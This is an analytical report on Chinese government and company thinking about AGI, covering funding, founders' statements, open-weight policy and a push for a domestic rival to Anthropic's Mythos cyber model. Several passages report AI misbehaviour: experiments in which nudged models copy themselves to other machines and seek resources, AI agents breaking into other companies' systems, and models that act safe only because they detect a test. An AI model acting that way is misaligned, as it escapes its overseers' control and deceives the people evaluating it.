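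CSET's researchers call AGI China's "national goal" and say that the national government shares it. Their footnote for that claim cites DeepSeek's description of itself and CSET's own 2023 study, which are weak evidence of the government's goals. They also expect Beijing to spread the Wuhan system across the country. Their evidence includes a Wuhan institute's slogan about serving "the whole country", but an institute seeking funding would have reason to say that whatever Beijing planned.

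A funding guide from January 2025 provides better evidence. In it, the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, invited proposals on AGI, including on a topic that closely resembles the simulator. So central government money is available for AGI research of this kind. But the scale in Wuhan doesn't suggest a crash programme. The city's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, less than the industry ministry had asked of a single cluster in its 2023 contest.

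The simulator would also appeal to officials who don't believe in AGI. A city government could pay for one just to predict traffic, protests and rumours.

### How China received Western forecasts

Chinese experts follow Western arguments about AI closely. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) notes that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with people such as Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Few English speakers do the same with interviews of Chinese experts.

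*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. In the scenario, China starts to take AGI seriously in mid-2026, gathers its researchers around one company and steals an American model.

A Chinese technology outlet covered the scenario within a day, and the article also ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream news sites. The article gave a timeline in which AI learns to improve itself in June 2027 and reaches AGI in July, but left out everything about China. A Chinese-subtitled video of a podcast with two of the scenario's authors stopped before the sections on the race with China and on AI that turns against its makers.

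Readers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, were less restrained in a thread that drew about 155,000 views in three days. Some took the forecast seriously because Kokotajlo had been right before, others dismissed it as half science fiction, and many objected to China being cast as the villain. A blogger on Tencent's news site responded to the line about China waking up in 2026 by asking whether it hadn't already done so.

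Most other posts found very few readers. The original website stayed accessible in China without special software, even though the scenario includes a coup against the Party. The censors may not have bothered with something so few people were reading, and the writers who cut the passages on China probably did so out of their own caution. Chinese readers could learn about the forecast of superintelligence in 2027 from a mainstream site, as long as the account left out China, but this doesn't show what officials thought of the forecast.

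In June 2026, Will Knight of WIRED attended a Beijing Academy of AI conference in the capital. His article *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too* described sessions on topics from recursive self-improvement to humanoid robots. Its best-known line, that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment", came from an American, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who spoke by video.

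The Chinese experts mostly feared hacking. *Świat czeka na katastrofę AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), the Polish site Spider's Web's retelling of the article, reports that Lin Yun of Shanghai Jiao Tong University expected AI to help attackers first and defenders later. An unnamed employee of a leading Chinese AI company said some of the country's most advanced models were no longer available for anyone to download because of safety concerns.

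Knight later said on a WIRED podcast that people in China seemed less interested in AGI than Americans were, and more interested in whether AI agents worked reliably. But he had also visited a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai whose experiments suggest that models, with a little nudging, will copy themselves to other machines and seek out resources. China's cyberspace regulator warned of a similar risk in 2025. Scientists can evidently worry about AI escaping control without thinking much about superintelligence.

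Other reporters had a different impression. Lin (2026) wrote in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* that China regards the fear of losing control of AI as a purely American problem. A New York Times report, summarised by Minval Politika, found that many in Chinese technology circles see warnings of doom as a trick to slow Chinese companies down. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua, told the newspaper that the industry often ignores such discussions because it thinks AI is still at a very early stage. Another person asked how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer was a threat, when the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity.

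These accounts are compatible. Knight went to a conference where safety was a major theme, so he met the people who worry about it. The Times described the wider industry, where such people are a minority.

### Do the leaders act on this advice?

A meeting with China's leaders doesn't show that they took anyone's advice. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of releasing his R1 model. The two leaders may have wanted to hear his opinion on AGI, or just to show the country that they backed a successful company.

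Changes in official language are better evidence, especially if a scientist used the words first. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a computer scientist who was then vice minister of science and technology, said China needed to explore the development of general AI by multiple paths (多路径探索通用人工智能发展). Two years later the Five-Year Plan called, in nearly the same words, for exploring "development paths" for general AI. Wu had long been interested in merging brain and machine intelligence, so the plan's openness to new approaches may owe something to scientists like him. But the phrase is plain enough that the plan's drafters could have arrived at it themselves.

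Warnings about danger may have reached China's leaders the same way. DigiChina's specialists noticed that Xi referred to "loss of control" (失控) in July 2026, where Chinese policy had usually used the vaguer "controllable". Singer and colleagues had already suggested, based on an earlier speech, that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), the regulator warned in its 2026 framework that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, and Huang was writing about self-improving machines in 2015. But Chinese officials could have picked up both ideas from foreign scientists, or from the news that summer about American AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

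The advisers have had less success with requests to spend more on safety or delay models. Huang wants China to invest as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, but doubts it will. His own academy hasn't become a major producer of safety research. Zhou's rule would mean holding back a model until safety work caught up, and the government has not made it a general requirement.

People who want AGI sooner have also been disappointed. Zhu told reporters at the annual political meetings in March 2024 that general AI was the strategic high ground of global technology competition and that winning the race for it was of "paramount importance to our nation", according to Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024). In the Five-Year Plan two years later, the government told officials only to "explore" general AI.

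## What do China's AI companies say they are building?

China's AI founders talk about AGI much more openly than its government does. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax say they are pursuing it, and Alibaba's chief executive has said superintelligence will follow. DeepSeek's claim seems believable because the company appears to have passed up easy profits. Alibaba's claim is harder to distinguish from a sales pitch, because its cloud business would profit from an AI boom even if superintelligence never arrived.

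### What the founders have said

Liang Wenfeng named AGI as his aim when DeepSeek had barely started. In 暗涌Waves' interview *The Madness of High-Flyer* (May 2023), he said AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could try next. He had set up DeepSeek as a separate company because its work had no direct connection with High-Flyer's trading. He didn't take money from outside investors until 2026.

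Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went further on 24 September 2025 at the company's annual Yunqi conference. The writer Afra, whose column for ChinaTalk includes the whole speech, calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Wu said that AGI, which he defined as human-level general cognition, now appeared to be a certainty and was only a beginning. He described three stages:

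1. **AI learns from people**, by reading what they have written.
2. **AI assists people**, by using tools and writing its own code.
3. **AI surpasses people**, by drawing on raw data from the world and retraining itself.

As an example of the third stage, Wu described how a car company plans next year's model. Its managers learn about drivers second-hand, through customer surveys and meetings. He said a superintelligence with direct access to all the data from the cars could design a far better one. He also predicted cures for diseases and interstellar travel, but gave no dates. The speech therefore clearly supports the third level of belief, that AI can reach human level, but does not quite reach the fourth, which requires superintelligence within years.

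On 10 January 2026, several of Alibaba's rivals shared a stage with one of its researchers in Beijing at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu organised with Tsinghua University. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, quoting a conversation with his company's chatbot, Kimi, said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress.

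Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, used the word "superintelligence" at the same event but meant something more limited. He said that computers can store more than people, write more complicated logic and search faster, and that a machine combining all three might exceed people in certain areas. Chess programs have exceeded people in one area for decades, but ASI usually means a system that does so in nearly every field.

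The meaning of AGI also varies. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that AGI is probably achievable as long as the definition is reasonable, and that the company had aimed for it since its founding. One common definition given in the interview is the average human level across a wide range of abilities. A machine could meet that standard and still be worse than a specialist at every job. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January summit that AGI is really about unusual problems, where someone has searched everywhere and found nobody to help.

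In an internal letter on 10 July 2026, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie committed the start-up to going "all in" on AGI, according to a news item on the trading site Webull. Tang sent a similar letter to his staff the next day.

Other well-known figures prefer to talk about AI's uses. According to Qian's summary, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that China wants AI to solve practical problems of development, whereas Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the start-up 01.AI, discussed deploying teams of AI agents in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (February 2026). An interest in deployment doesn't show that someone rejects AGI, since Wu's second stage is also about agents.

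### What do they mean by AI that improves itself?

American laboratories usually picture recursive self-improvement happening entirely inside computers, where with enough chips it could speed up very quickly and end in an intelligence explosion. Qian argues that people in China tend to imagine a slower cycle that passes through the physical world. Zhang Peng describes it as building a brain that understands language and images, then giving it hands and feet. The AI predicts what an action will do, tries it, and uses the result to correct itself. A robot learning to load a dishwasher, for example, might take about a minute per attempt and sometimes break a plate, so it couldn't practise as fast as a program that plays chess against itself.

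Wu also wants AI to work outside the computer. He argues that text contains only what people have already expressed, so a system that learns only from text will run out of new things to learn.

Qian thinks both conviction and a shortage of advanced chips have influenced these ideas. Chinese companies can't buy enough of these chips, so they have a motive to prefer a theory in which chips matter less and China's factories and robots matter more. That motive doesn't make the theory wrong. American laboratories have plenty of chips, and their theory, in which chips matter more, is just as convenient for them.

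In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, Liang puts the robots last, which complicates Qian's account. The transcript spread online in July 2026. The copy on the investment site Gelonghui carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and Bloomberg had not verified it either. But Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next round of fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This is some evidence that the transcript is at least partly real, since Liang would have had less reason to be frustrated by a complete fabrication.

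In the transcript, Liang describes AI progress as a staircase, with chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, as the step for 2025 and agents as the step for 2026. Continual learning comes next. Liang gives the example of a new employee who, after two months in the office, hears "ask Xiao Wang to come in" and knows who Xiao Wang is and where to find him. An AI has to be told this every time. Liang says that if AI could learn on the job for two months as people do, it could replace them.

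A model that can do everything people can do could also develop its own successor. Liang says this is the moment people call the singularity, but he expects a gradual and possibly long process. AI would move into robots that do housework and look after old people only after that. He prefers this order because it is less work, since the AI could by then develop the robots itself.

So DeepSeek's cycle of self-improvement takes place in software, like the American one, but it is slow. Qian's contrast is more accurate about speed than about robots.

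Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, also expects gradual change. He told the January summit that self-improvement had already begun. Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project, he said, and the coding company Cursor was retraining its models every few hours on what users did. He thought the bigger difficulty was imagining what a real breakthrough would look like, such as a trading system that made a lot of money or a solution to a scientific problem that people had failed to solve. Lin added that people who build the models see steady progress, even though it feels explosive to everyone else.

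Yao returned to the subject in June 2026, in response to the complaint that Tencent was slow. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, he said many people in Silicon Valley think everyone will be out of work in two years and are rushing to make enough money to retire. He thought AI had only just begun, and compared the present to the birth of the personal computer in the 1970s. He wanted to build a long-term organisation in China based on AGI. A company that has fallen behind has an obvious interest in saying the race will be long, but Yao had said much the same in January.

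Some Chinese organisations are working on self-improving AI. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, announced that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its new code. Qian thinks both were in effect attempting recursive self-improvement, though neither used the term.

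The institute's claim is closer to AI doing AI research, because designing networks is part of that research. Still, a hundred new designs matter only if some of them are better than the old ones. MiniMax's figure shows that AI writes much of the code, but its engineers may still decide what to build and which experiments to run.

### Tang Jie's two-year plan

Tang's letter of 11 July 2026 is the most direct commitment to self-improving AI by the head of a Chinese company. He called the plan "Touch High" and said that Zhipu would spend two years on AGI research instead of short-term sales. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) gives its four priorities:

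- **Long-horizon tasks**, which take an AI system hours or days to finish instead of seconds.
- **Autonomous agent systems**, which carry out work without step-by-step instructions.
- **Fully self-training**, in which models take over their own training.
- **Extreme safety governance**, which includes research on how models reach their decisions.

"Anything short of the summit is failure," Tang wrote, as quoted in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. The two years are the length of the investment, not a forecast that AGI will arrive by mid-2028.

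The priorities on self-training and safety are connected. Developers now influence what a model learns by choosing its data and rewarding the answers they like. If the model does this itself, they need another way to find out what it has learned. Tang's answer is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers trace the calculations inside a model to see what produced a given answer. This might let them catch a model that gives safe answers for bad reasons, such as detecting that it is being tested.

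Mint reports that Tang promised to spend billions of dollars on this, while TechNode's summary names interpretability as a major direction for safety research but gives no amount. Even $2 billion would be more than a quarter of the $7 billion that DeepSeek raised in its first funding round, a record for a Chinese technology start-up, and this kind of research brings in no customers. The figure is hard to believe until Zhipu publishes accounts that show the spending, or at least hires the researchers and releases their results.

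The letters' timing is another reason for caution. According to Webull, Tang's and Yan's letters appeared just as their companies completed a new round of financing and restrictions on selling some of their shares expired. Early shareholders could now sell, so a founder who wanted them to hold on had good reason to describe much bigger rewards ahead.

But at the January summit, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong, Tang warned that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening. He said Chinese companies were releasing open models and feeling good about themselves, while the best American models stayed closed.

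### Is AGI just a buzzword?

Afra, who spent five weeks among Chinese AI start-ups in the summer of 2025, describes a "faith gap" in which people in the industry talk about AGI constantly (Beijing had an AGI Bar) but don't believe in it. She found that founders mostly wanted to sell hardware and apps, and were watching Silicon Valley for the next thing to copy.

The best evidence that "AGI" has become a fashionable term is "Way to AGI", an online collection of guides that had drawn more than two million visitors by September 2025. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* found that only two of the site's hundreds of documents dealt with AGI as a concept, and both were mostly about business trends. Much of the rest was practical advice on making simple chatbots and earning money from them, and some members used the site to draw beginners into their own paid courses. Members started a database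 of research papers on AI agents in mid-2023 but had abandoned it by that December.

The site also ranks the world's "AI leaders" and gives a quotation from each. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, is ninth, the highest of anyone based in China. Only two of the 26 quotations mention AGI. Even Liang's quotation is about the advantages of open source.

Even if hobbyists use a word so loosely that it loses its meaning, we learn little from this about the people who run the laboratories. It is more useful to ask what each company gains from such talk and what it has given up.

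Wu may believe everything in his speech, but Alibaba gains a great deal from it and would have had good reason to let him give it even if he didn't believe it. He called for computing infrastructure on an immense scale, which Alibaba Cloud sells, and repeated a plan to invest 380 billion yuan in it over three years. The company's share price jumped. ChinaTalk, introducing Afra's column, described Wu's delivery as sincere but said the share price probably explained more of his motive. Less than four months later, Lin said that serving customers used the vast majority of his team's computing power, while American companies put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models. A company that put superintelligence first would presumably try to shift most of its computing power to research.

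Talk of AGI helps DeepSeek hire. "What attracts the best talent is obviously the solving of the world's hardest problems," Liang said in July 2024, as quoted in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In the leaked transcript, he calls keeping his team together the company's greatest interest, perhaps its only one. This gives him a motive for talking about AGI, but it isn't much of a reason to doubt him, because researchers who joined to build AGI would notice fairly soon if nobody was trying to.

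DeepSeek's choices support what Liang says. If the transcript is accurate, the company made little effort to keep the many new users it gained in early 2025. Liang compares such business to sesame seeds and a larger prize later on to a watermelon. DeepSeek stays out of video generation, which he considers a good business but irrelevant to intelligence. Employees are supposed to spend no more than half their time on assigned work and the rest on research they choose themselves. When the company cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been, staff cheered in the group chat.

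Some of this also makes business sense. Liang says DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months, and that other companies can't make a profit by running its open models at that price. DeepSeek has also been preparing to list on the stock market, according to Fan and Li. But there is evidence of his priorities beyond the leak. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported two months earlier that he was telling investors the same thing, and he had named the goal three years before he needed their money. He has the strongest claim of any of the founders to be believed, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also judges him sincere, largely because he has put so much of his own fortune into the project.

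### AGI without superintelligence?

Perhaps Chinese founders believe in AGI but not in ASI. Wu is a clear exception, at least in public. Tang's modest use of "superintelligence" and Liang's expectations about business fit the idea better.

Liang expects AI to account for perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the economy. He thinks any company that tries to keep a large share of this for itself will lose to one that is content with less. In the end, he says, AI companies will differ mainly in cost, timing and how pleasant their products are to use. He says he would willingly help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's work, and that most setbacks would delay AGI by a year at worst.

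Someone who expected an intelligence explosion would think it reckless to give a competitor the recipe, because if AI could quickly build much better AI, a year's delay might decide the outcome. Liang believes in AGI and in AI that improves itself, but he doesn't believe that the first company to get there will take everything. He seems to expect companies to keep competing on price even when machines can replace office workers and design their own successors.

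What the companies say about safety also suggests that they don't expect superintelligence soon. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up during four hours with investors. Yang mentioned fear only as something to overcome. In an article carried by Mint, some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories said that a threat to human existence seemed distant because their models still trailed American ones by months or more. Tang's pledge is the main exception. A founder can believe in superintelligence and think it will be harmless, but one who expected it soon would probably say more about controlling it.

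### Did the words come from the state?

The dates suggest that the companies didn't get their goal from the government. High-Flyer announced its move into large models on 11 April 2023, seventeen days before the Politburo's sentence on general AI, although Liang's interview about AGI came out a few weeks after that sentence. Wu spoke about superintelligence a month after the State Council released AI Plus, but the plan's goals don't even mention AGI. Afra traces the style of Wu's speech to Silicon Valley.

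Influence in the other direction is harder to establish. Qian believes scientists' ideas about AGI have reached the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. She points out that the plan promotes "swarm intelligence" (群体智能), a term Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University used in a 2025 speech on AGI. But the State Council had already listed it as a research area in 2017, so the drafters could have taken it from earlier government documents. She also compares the plan's pairing of general-purpose and industry-specific models with an idea that Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed in 2024. That match is closer, but planners who wanted AI in factories might have had the same idea independently.

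The term "superintelligence" is less established in official language, and the plan's passage on AI does not use it. In July 2026, on the day Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Fudan University centre released a report there titled *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. Academics could evidently use the term at a state-backed event, though their report is not government policy.

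Local publicity has the clearest example of officials borrowing a company's language. The Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), published on the city's English website on 30 July, announced a new model from Zhipu and called it the world's first listed company centred on AGI. That sounds like the company's own description of itself. City officials can repeat it without deciding whether AGI is coming, and they have good reason to, since they want more such companies to list.

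## How do the state and the AI companies work together?

China's government influences AI companies mostly by investing in them, lending them money, giving them computing power and buying their products. This support makes some choices cheaper than others. Direct orders are rarer, and the clearest ones forbid companies from doing certain things, such as selling themselves to Americans. DeepSeek made its breakthrough with its parent company's money, although the state has since become a shareholder.

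The Party calls a closer arrangement the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), in which the state gathers government, company and research resources behind a strategic technology. The Jamestown Foundation argues that AI already works this way. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. ChinaTalk looked for a whole-nation effort on AGI in early 2025 and saw no sign of one. The two sources describe some of the same programmes but disagree about whether anyone in Beijing decides what the companies build.

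### Investment funds

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a ministry, province or city sets up to steer money into chosen industries. It usually works like this:

1. The government body puts in part of the money and says which industries the fund is for.
2. The fund's managers raise the rest, often from state-owned companies and banks.
3. The managers buy shares in companies that fit the brief.
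4. After some years they sell the shares, ideally at a profit.

Officials choose the industry, managers choose the companies, and founders still decide most of what gets built.

Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which retold a New York Times report. That averages less than $8 billion a year, though the spending was surely uneven. The funding is weak evidence of interest in AGI, because ChatGPT appeared only about a year before the period ended, and for most of the period the best-known Chinese AI companies made products such as face-recognition systems. One of them, SenseTime, was for a time in 2018 the world's most valuable AI start-up.

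Zhipu trains large models and said it wanted to build AGI before state-led funds invested in it. According to ChinaTalk, several of these funds invested in March 2025, after Zhipu had raised $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent. A state shareholder can ask for information, press for a local office and introduce the company to government customers. That gives officials some influence over where the company expands and whom it sells to, but much less over what its researchers discover.

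The central government has funds too. Its chip fund, known as the "Big Fund", dates from 2014 and provided the $47 billion that ChinaTalk's debaters argued over. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund dates from early 2025 and owns part of DeepSeek.

### Loans from state banks

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised AI companies one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years in equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. Leasing helps companies that need expensive chips, because the bank can buy the equipment and the companies can pay in instalments.

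The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, hosted the launch with the heads of Zhipu, China Mobile and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among others. The NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the body that oversees state-owned companies sent representatives. Ge called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security", which expresses the second level of belief, that AI is decisive for national power.

It is less clear how much of this money could go towards AGI. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate pointed out that the programme also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks prefer safe, mature technologies. The Believer replied that Ge had named computing centres in the country's designated data hubs as a priority. Both can be right, because a cautious bank would rather lend to a data centre with paying tenants, which can repay the loan whether or not AGI arrives, than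 to a laboratory with a new theory of intelligence. The laboratory might still benefit by renting capacity in the data centre.

### Free computing power

Cities often give companies computing power instead of cash. Enikos reports that in a technology park outside Beijing, the city government offers companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Hundreds of companies there work on advanced chips and AI models.

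A start-up training a model normally has to buy chips or rent them from a cloud company before it has any customers. If a city government lends it the chips, the start-up can spend its investors' money on researchers instead. The city gets jobs, future tax revenue and a project to show visiting central government officials.

Other places hold contests, such as one for applications of general AI that Anhui province hosted in late 2023. It drew more than 300 teams, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Some winners could receive multimillion-dollar subsidies if they set up in the province. The foundation interprets such contests as local governments carrying out the Party's frontier goals. They also closely resemble the ordinary competition between Chinese provinces to attract employers, in which officials subsidize companies as much for locating in the province as for their technology.

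Local support also reaches companies that have nothing to do with large models. Enikos gives the example of Xeno Dynamics in Shenzhen, which makes robotic exoskeletons for people who have trouble moving. It has received tax breaks and millions in support.

### Laboratories and customers

State laboratories can do research that would be hard to justify to investors. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, where Zhu Songchun is developing his simulated child, has the backing of the city government and the ministries of science and education. Peking and Tsinghua universities are its partners.

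Companies benefit when such institutions publish their results and when their researchers leave for industry. For example, the investment firm Shanda recruited Dai Jifeng, an associate professor at Tsinghua, to build an AGI venture that could compete with DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation sees this as private capital following the Party's priorities. But Shanda also had an obvious motive of its own, since many investors in 2025 must have wanted a company like DeepSeek.

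Public procurement helps a company once it has something to sell. When a hospital or county office orders a system, the company earns money and gains a customer it can mention to others. In April 2025, Xi asked for government procurement to support AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the leadership also encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster after DeepSeek's success. Procurement favours adoption over frontier research, because a county office wants a product that already works.

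### What did founders get from meeting Li and Xi?

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of releasing the R1 model in January 2025. In February, Xi told a meeting of leading figures from the technology industry, including Liang, that the time was right for private companies to show what they could do, and asked them to unite in their thinking and serve the country.

The meeting reassured the founders after several years in which the government had punished large technology companies. ChinaTalk's Skeptic read it as a clear signal that the crackdown was over. But the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Liang's conversation with Premier Li was supposedly about the government's annual work report, which then stuck to applications. The Skeptic concluded that if Liang had hoped to persuade Li to push for AGI, he failed.

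DeepSeek also took no state investment for another sixteen months. Liang was refusing all outside money at the time, so this doesn't show that the state was unwilling to invest.

Praise from leaders doesn't protect a company for long. In 2013 Li Keqiang, then premier, invited Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to exclusive meetings and praised the company for creating jobs. Alibaba later became a target of the crackdown.

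Pan Yunhe, an AI researcher and vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, seems to have had far more influence on policy than Liang. In June 2014 Xi told China's top scientists that he had read a report predicting that intelligent robots would transform the world economy, and had wondered whether Chinese manufacturers could compete. According to Enikos, Pan then formed a team to plan long-term AI strategy, and parts of the State Council's 2017 plan are almost identical to a paper he wrote. Pan already worked inside the state and gave officials text they could use, while Liang had a famous product but, as far as is known, no plan for them to adopt.

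In February 2026 Xi visited a technology park outside Beijing and told the businesspeople, researchers and officials there to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. This is the idea behind the whole-nation system, and it sounds bolder than his warnings about overbuilding a month earlier. But he doesn't seem to have named AGI among those undertakings. The remark could apply to many technologies, since the park's exhibition hall also shows chips designed for nuclear missiles and brain implants that might help paralysed patients speak.

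### Who asked for a Chinese Mythos?

Beijing's interest in Anthropic's Mythos model is the best-documented case of it wanting a particular frontier ability. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and let only selected organisations use it. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models.

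Mint reported that Beijing has pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos, but the article doesn't identify the officials or the companies, or explain what the push involved. Officials might have summoned founders and set a deadline, offered them chips, or just made it known that the leadership was worried.

More is known about the talks that the Ministry of Commerce held with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in the weeks before early July 2026. The NDRC also sent officials. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, is based on three people familiar with the discussions. Two of them said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. But the talks were reportedly about how to keep China's best models away from foreigners, so the report doesn't show that these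 were the meetings where officials asked for a Chinese Mythos.

Some of the pressure came from the cybersecurity firm 360. In June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a bug-finding system that he called "China's version of Mythos". He said that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others", according to NDTV Profit's *China Has The Answer To Mythos?*. He argued that if Americans could scan software this way and Chinese companies couldn't, the result would be "one-way transparency".

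Zhou is a member of China's top political advisory body, and 360 is a major supplier to government customers, so he was telling the state it needed something his company was ready to sell. 360 said its system had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had verified 105, or about 3%.

Zhipu was also moving in this direction on its own. In June, Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model could already match American models at finding security bugs, though it trailed them at other tasks. The same month, Tang Jie told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

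On 14 August Zhipu released GLM-5.3 and published its own scores on two cybersecurity tests, which Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares with those of Mythos 5:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws in source code | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | How far the model gets towards a working attack | 54.4% | 78% |

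Nobody outside Zhipu had verified the GLM-5.3 scores. If they are right, the model matched Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them. It would give Chinese officials much of what they needed to fix security flaws in the country's power grid, but it would not be as good a weapon as the American model.

Zhipu said it had a Chinese equivalent of Mythos a few months after Beijing made clear it wanted one, but the timing doesn't show that Zhipu built the model because Beijing asked. Zhipu competes with Anthropic for programmers' business, so it already had a reason to improve its models' coding, and a model that gets better at writing code often gets better at finding mistakes in it. Official pressure may have made the company work faster or pay more attention to security, but the reports don't show that it changed what Zhipu was doing.

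The state could help AI companies by threatening to retaliate against Washington, which no company could do alone. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on AI developers that had stolen American intellectual property. Kimi K3 was said to rival some of the best American models. China's commerce ministry answered that it would take "all necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Officials were drawing up possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies. They also asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use its systems for normal purposes.

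### Is giving models away a state policy?

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers abroad like these models because they are cheap. In September 2026, five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, came from Chinese companies (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*).

Officials encourage open-source AI. In June 2025 MIIT called for "high-level AI open-source communities", and Xi praised openness at the World AI Conference in July 2026. A ChinaTalk writer saw no coordinated strategy by Beijing to have companies give their models away in order to ruin American competitors, though he thought one might be emerging.

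The companies have their own reasons for releasing open models. A free model is a good advertisement for a start-up that few foreigners have heard of, and several founders seem to believe in openness as a principle. While raising money in 2026, Liang promised to keep building open-source models, even though some of his investors wanted DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users.

Parts of the state have also begun to doubt whether openness is wise for the strongest models. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, neither the company nor the government can take it back. The commerce ministry's talks covered limits on both open and closed models, although these might apply only to future ones. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a system with three tiers, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published:

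- **Basic open-source tools** would need only a simple filing.
- **More advanced technologies** would need a security review.
- **The most sensitive frontier models** would be barred from public release or restricted to use inside China.

In August Zhipu delayed the open release of GLM-5.3's weights, although Exame described the model as already available to download. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who said this was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The researcher took it as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models.

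That may be right, but Zhipu had taken part in the commerce ministry's talks only weeks before. It could have been acting on a hint from officials, or guessing what they would want. It could also have wanted to sell access to the model for a while before giving it away.

### What do companies need permission for?

Baidu showed a first version of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023, but had to wait months before opening it to the general public. It needed a licence under rules on generative AI that the internet regulator, the CAC, was still finishing. Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, so the authorities were willing to slow them down to keep control.

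By mid-2024 CAC officials were testing models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. They asked each model questions, many about Xi or politically sensitive topics, and looked at its training data and safety procedures. Companies had to compile thousands of sensitive keywords and questions and update the list every week. A worker at an AI company in Hangzhou said that passing took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

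A model could refuse no more than 5% of the questions in the safety tests, so a company couldn't pass just by making its model refuse to talk about politics. The cap suggests that officials wanted chatbots to be useful as well as obedient.

Singer and Sheehan find that Chinese AI policy cycles between looser and stricter control. When the leadership thinks China is behind, it uses technology to help the economy grow and gives companies more freedom. When it feels strong, it tightens ideological control. DeepSeek's success made policy harder to predict because it raised the leaders' confidence while the economy was still weak.

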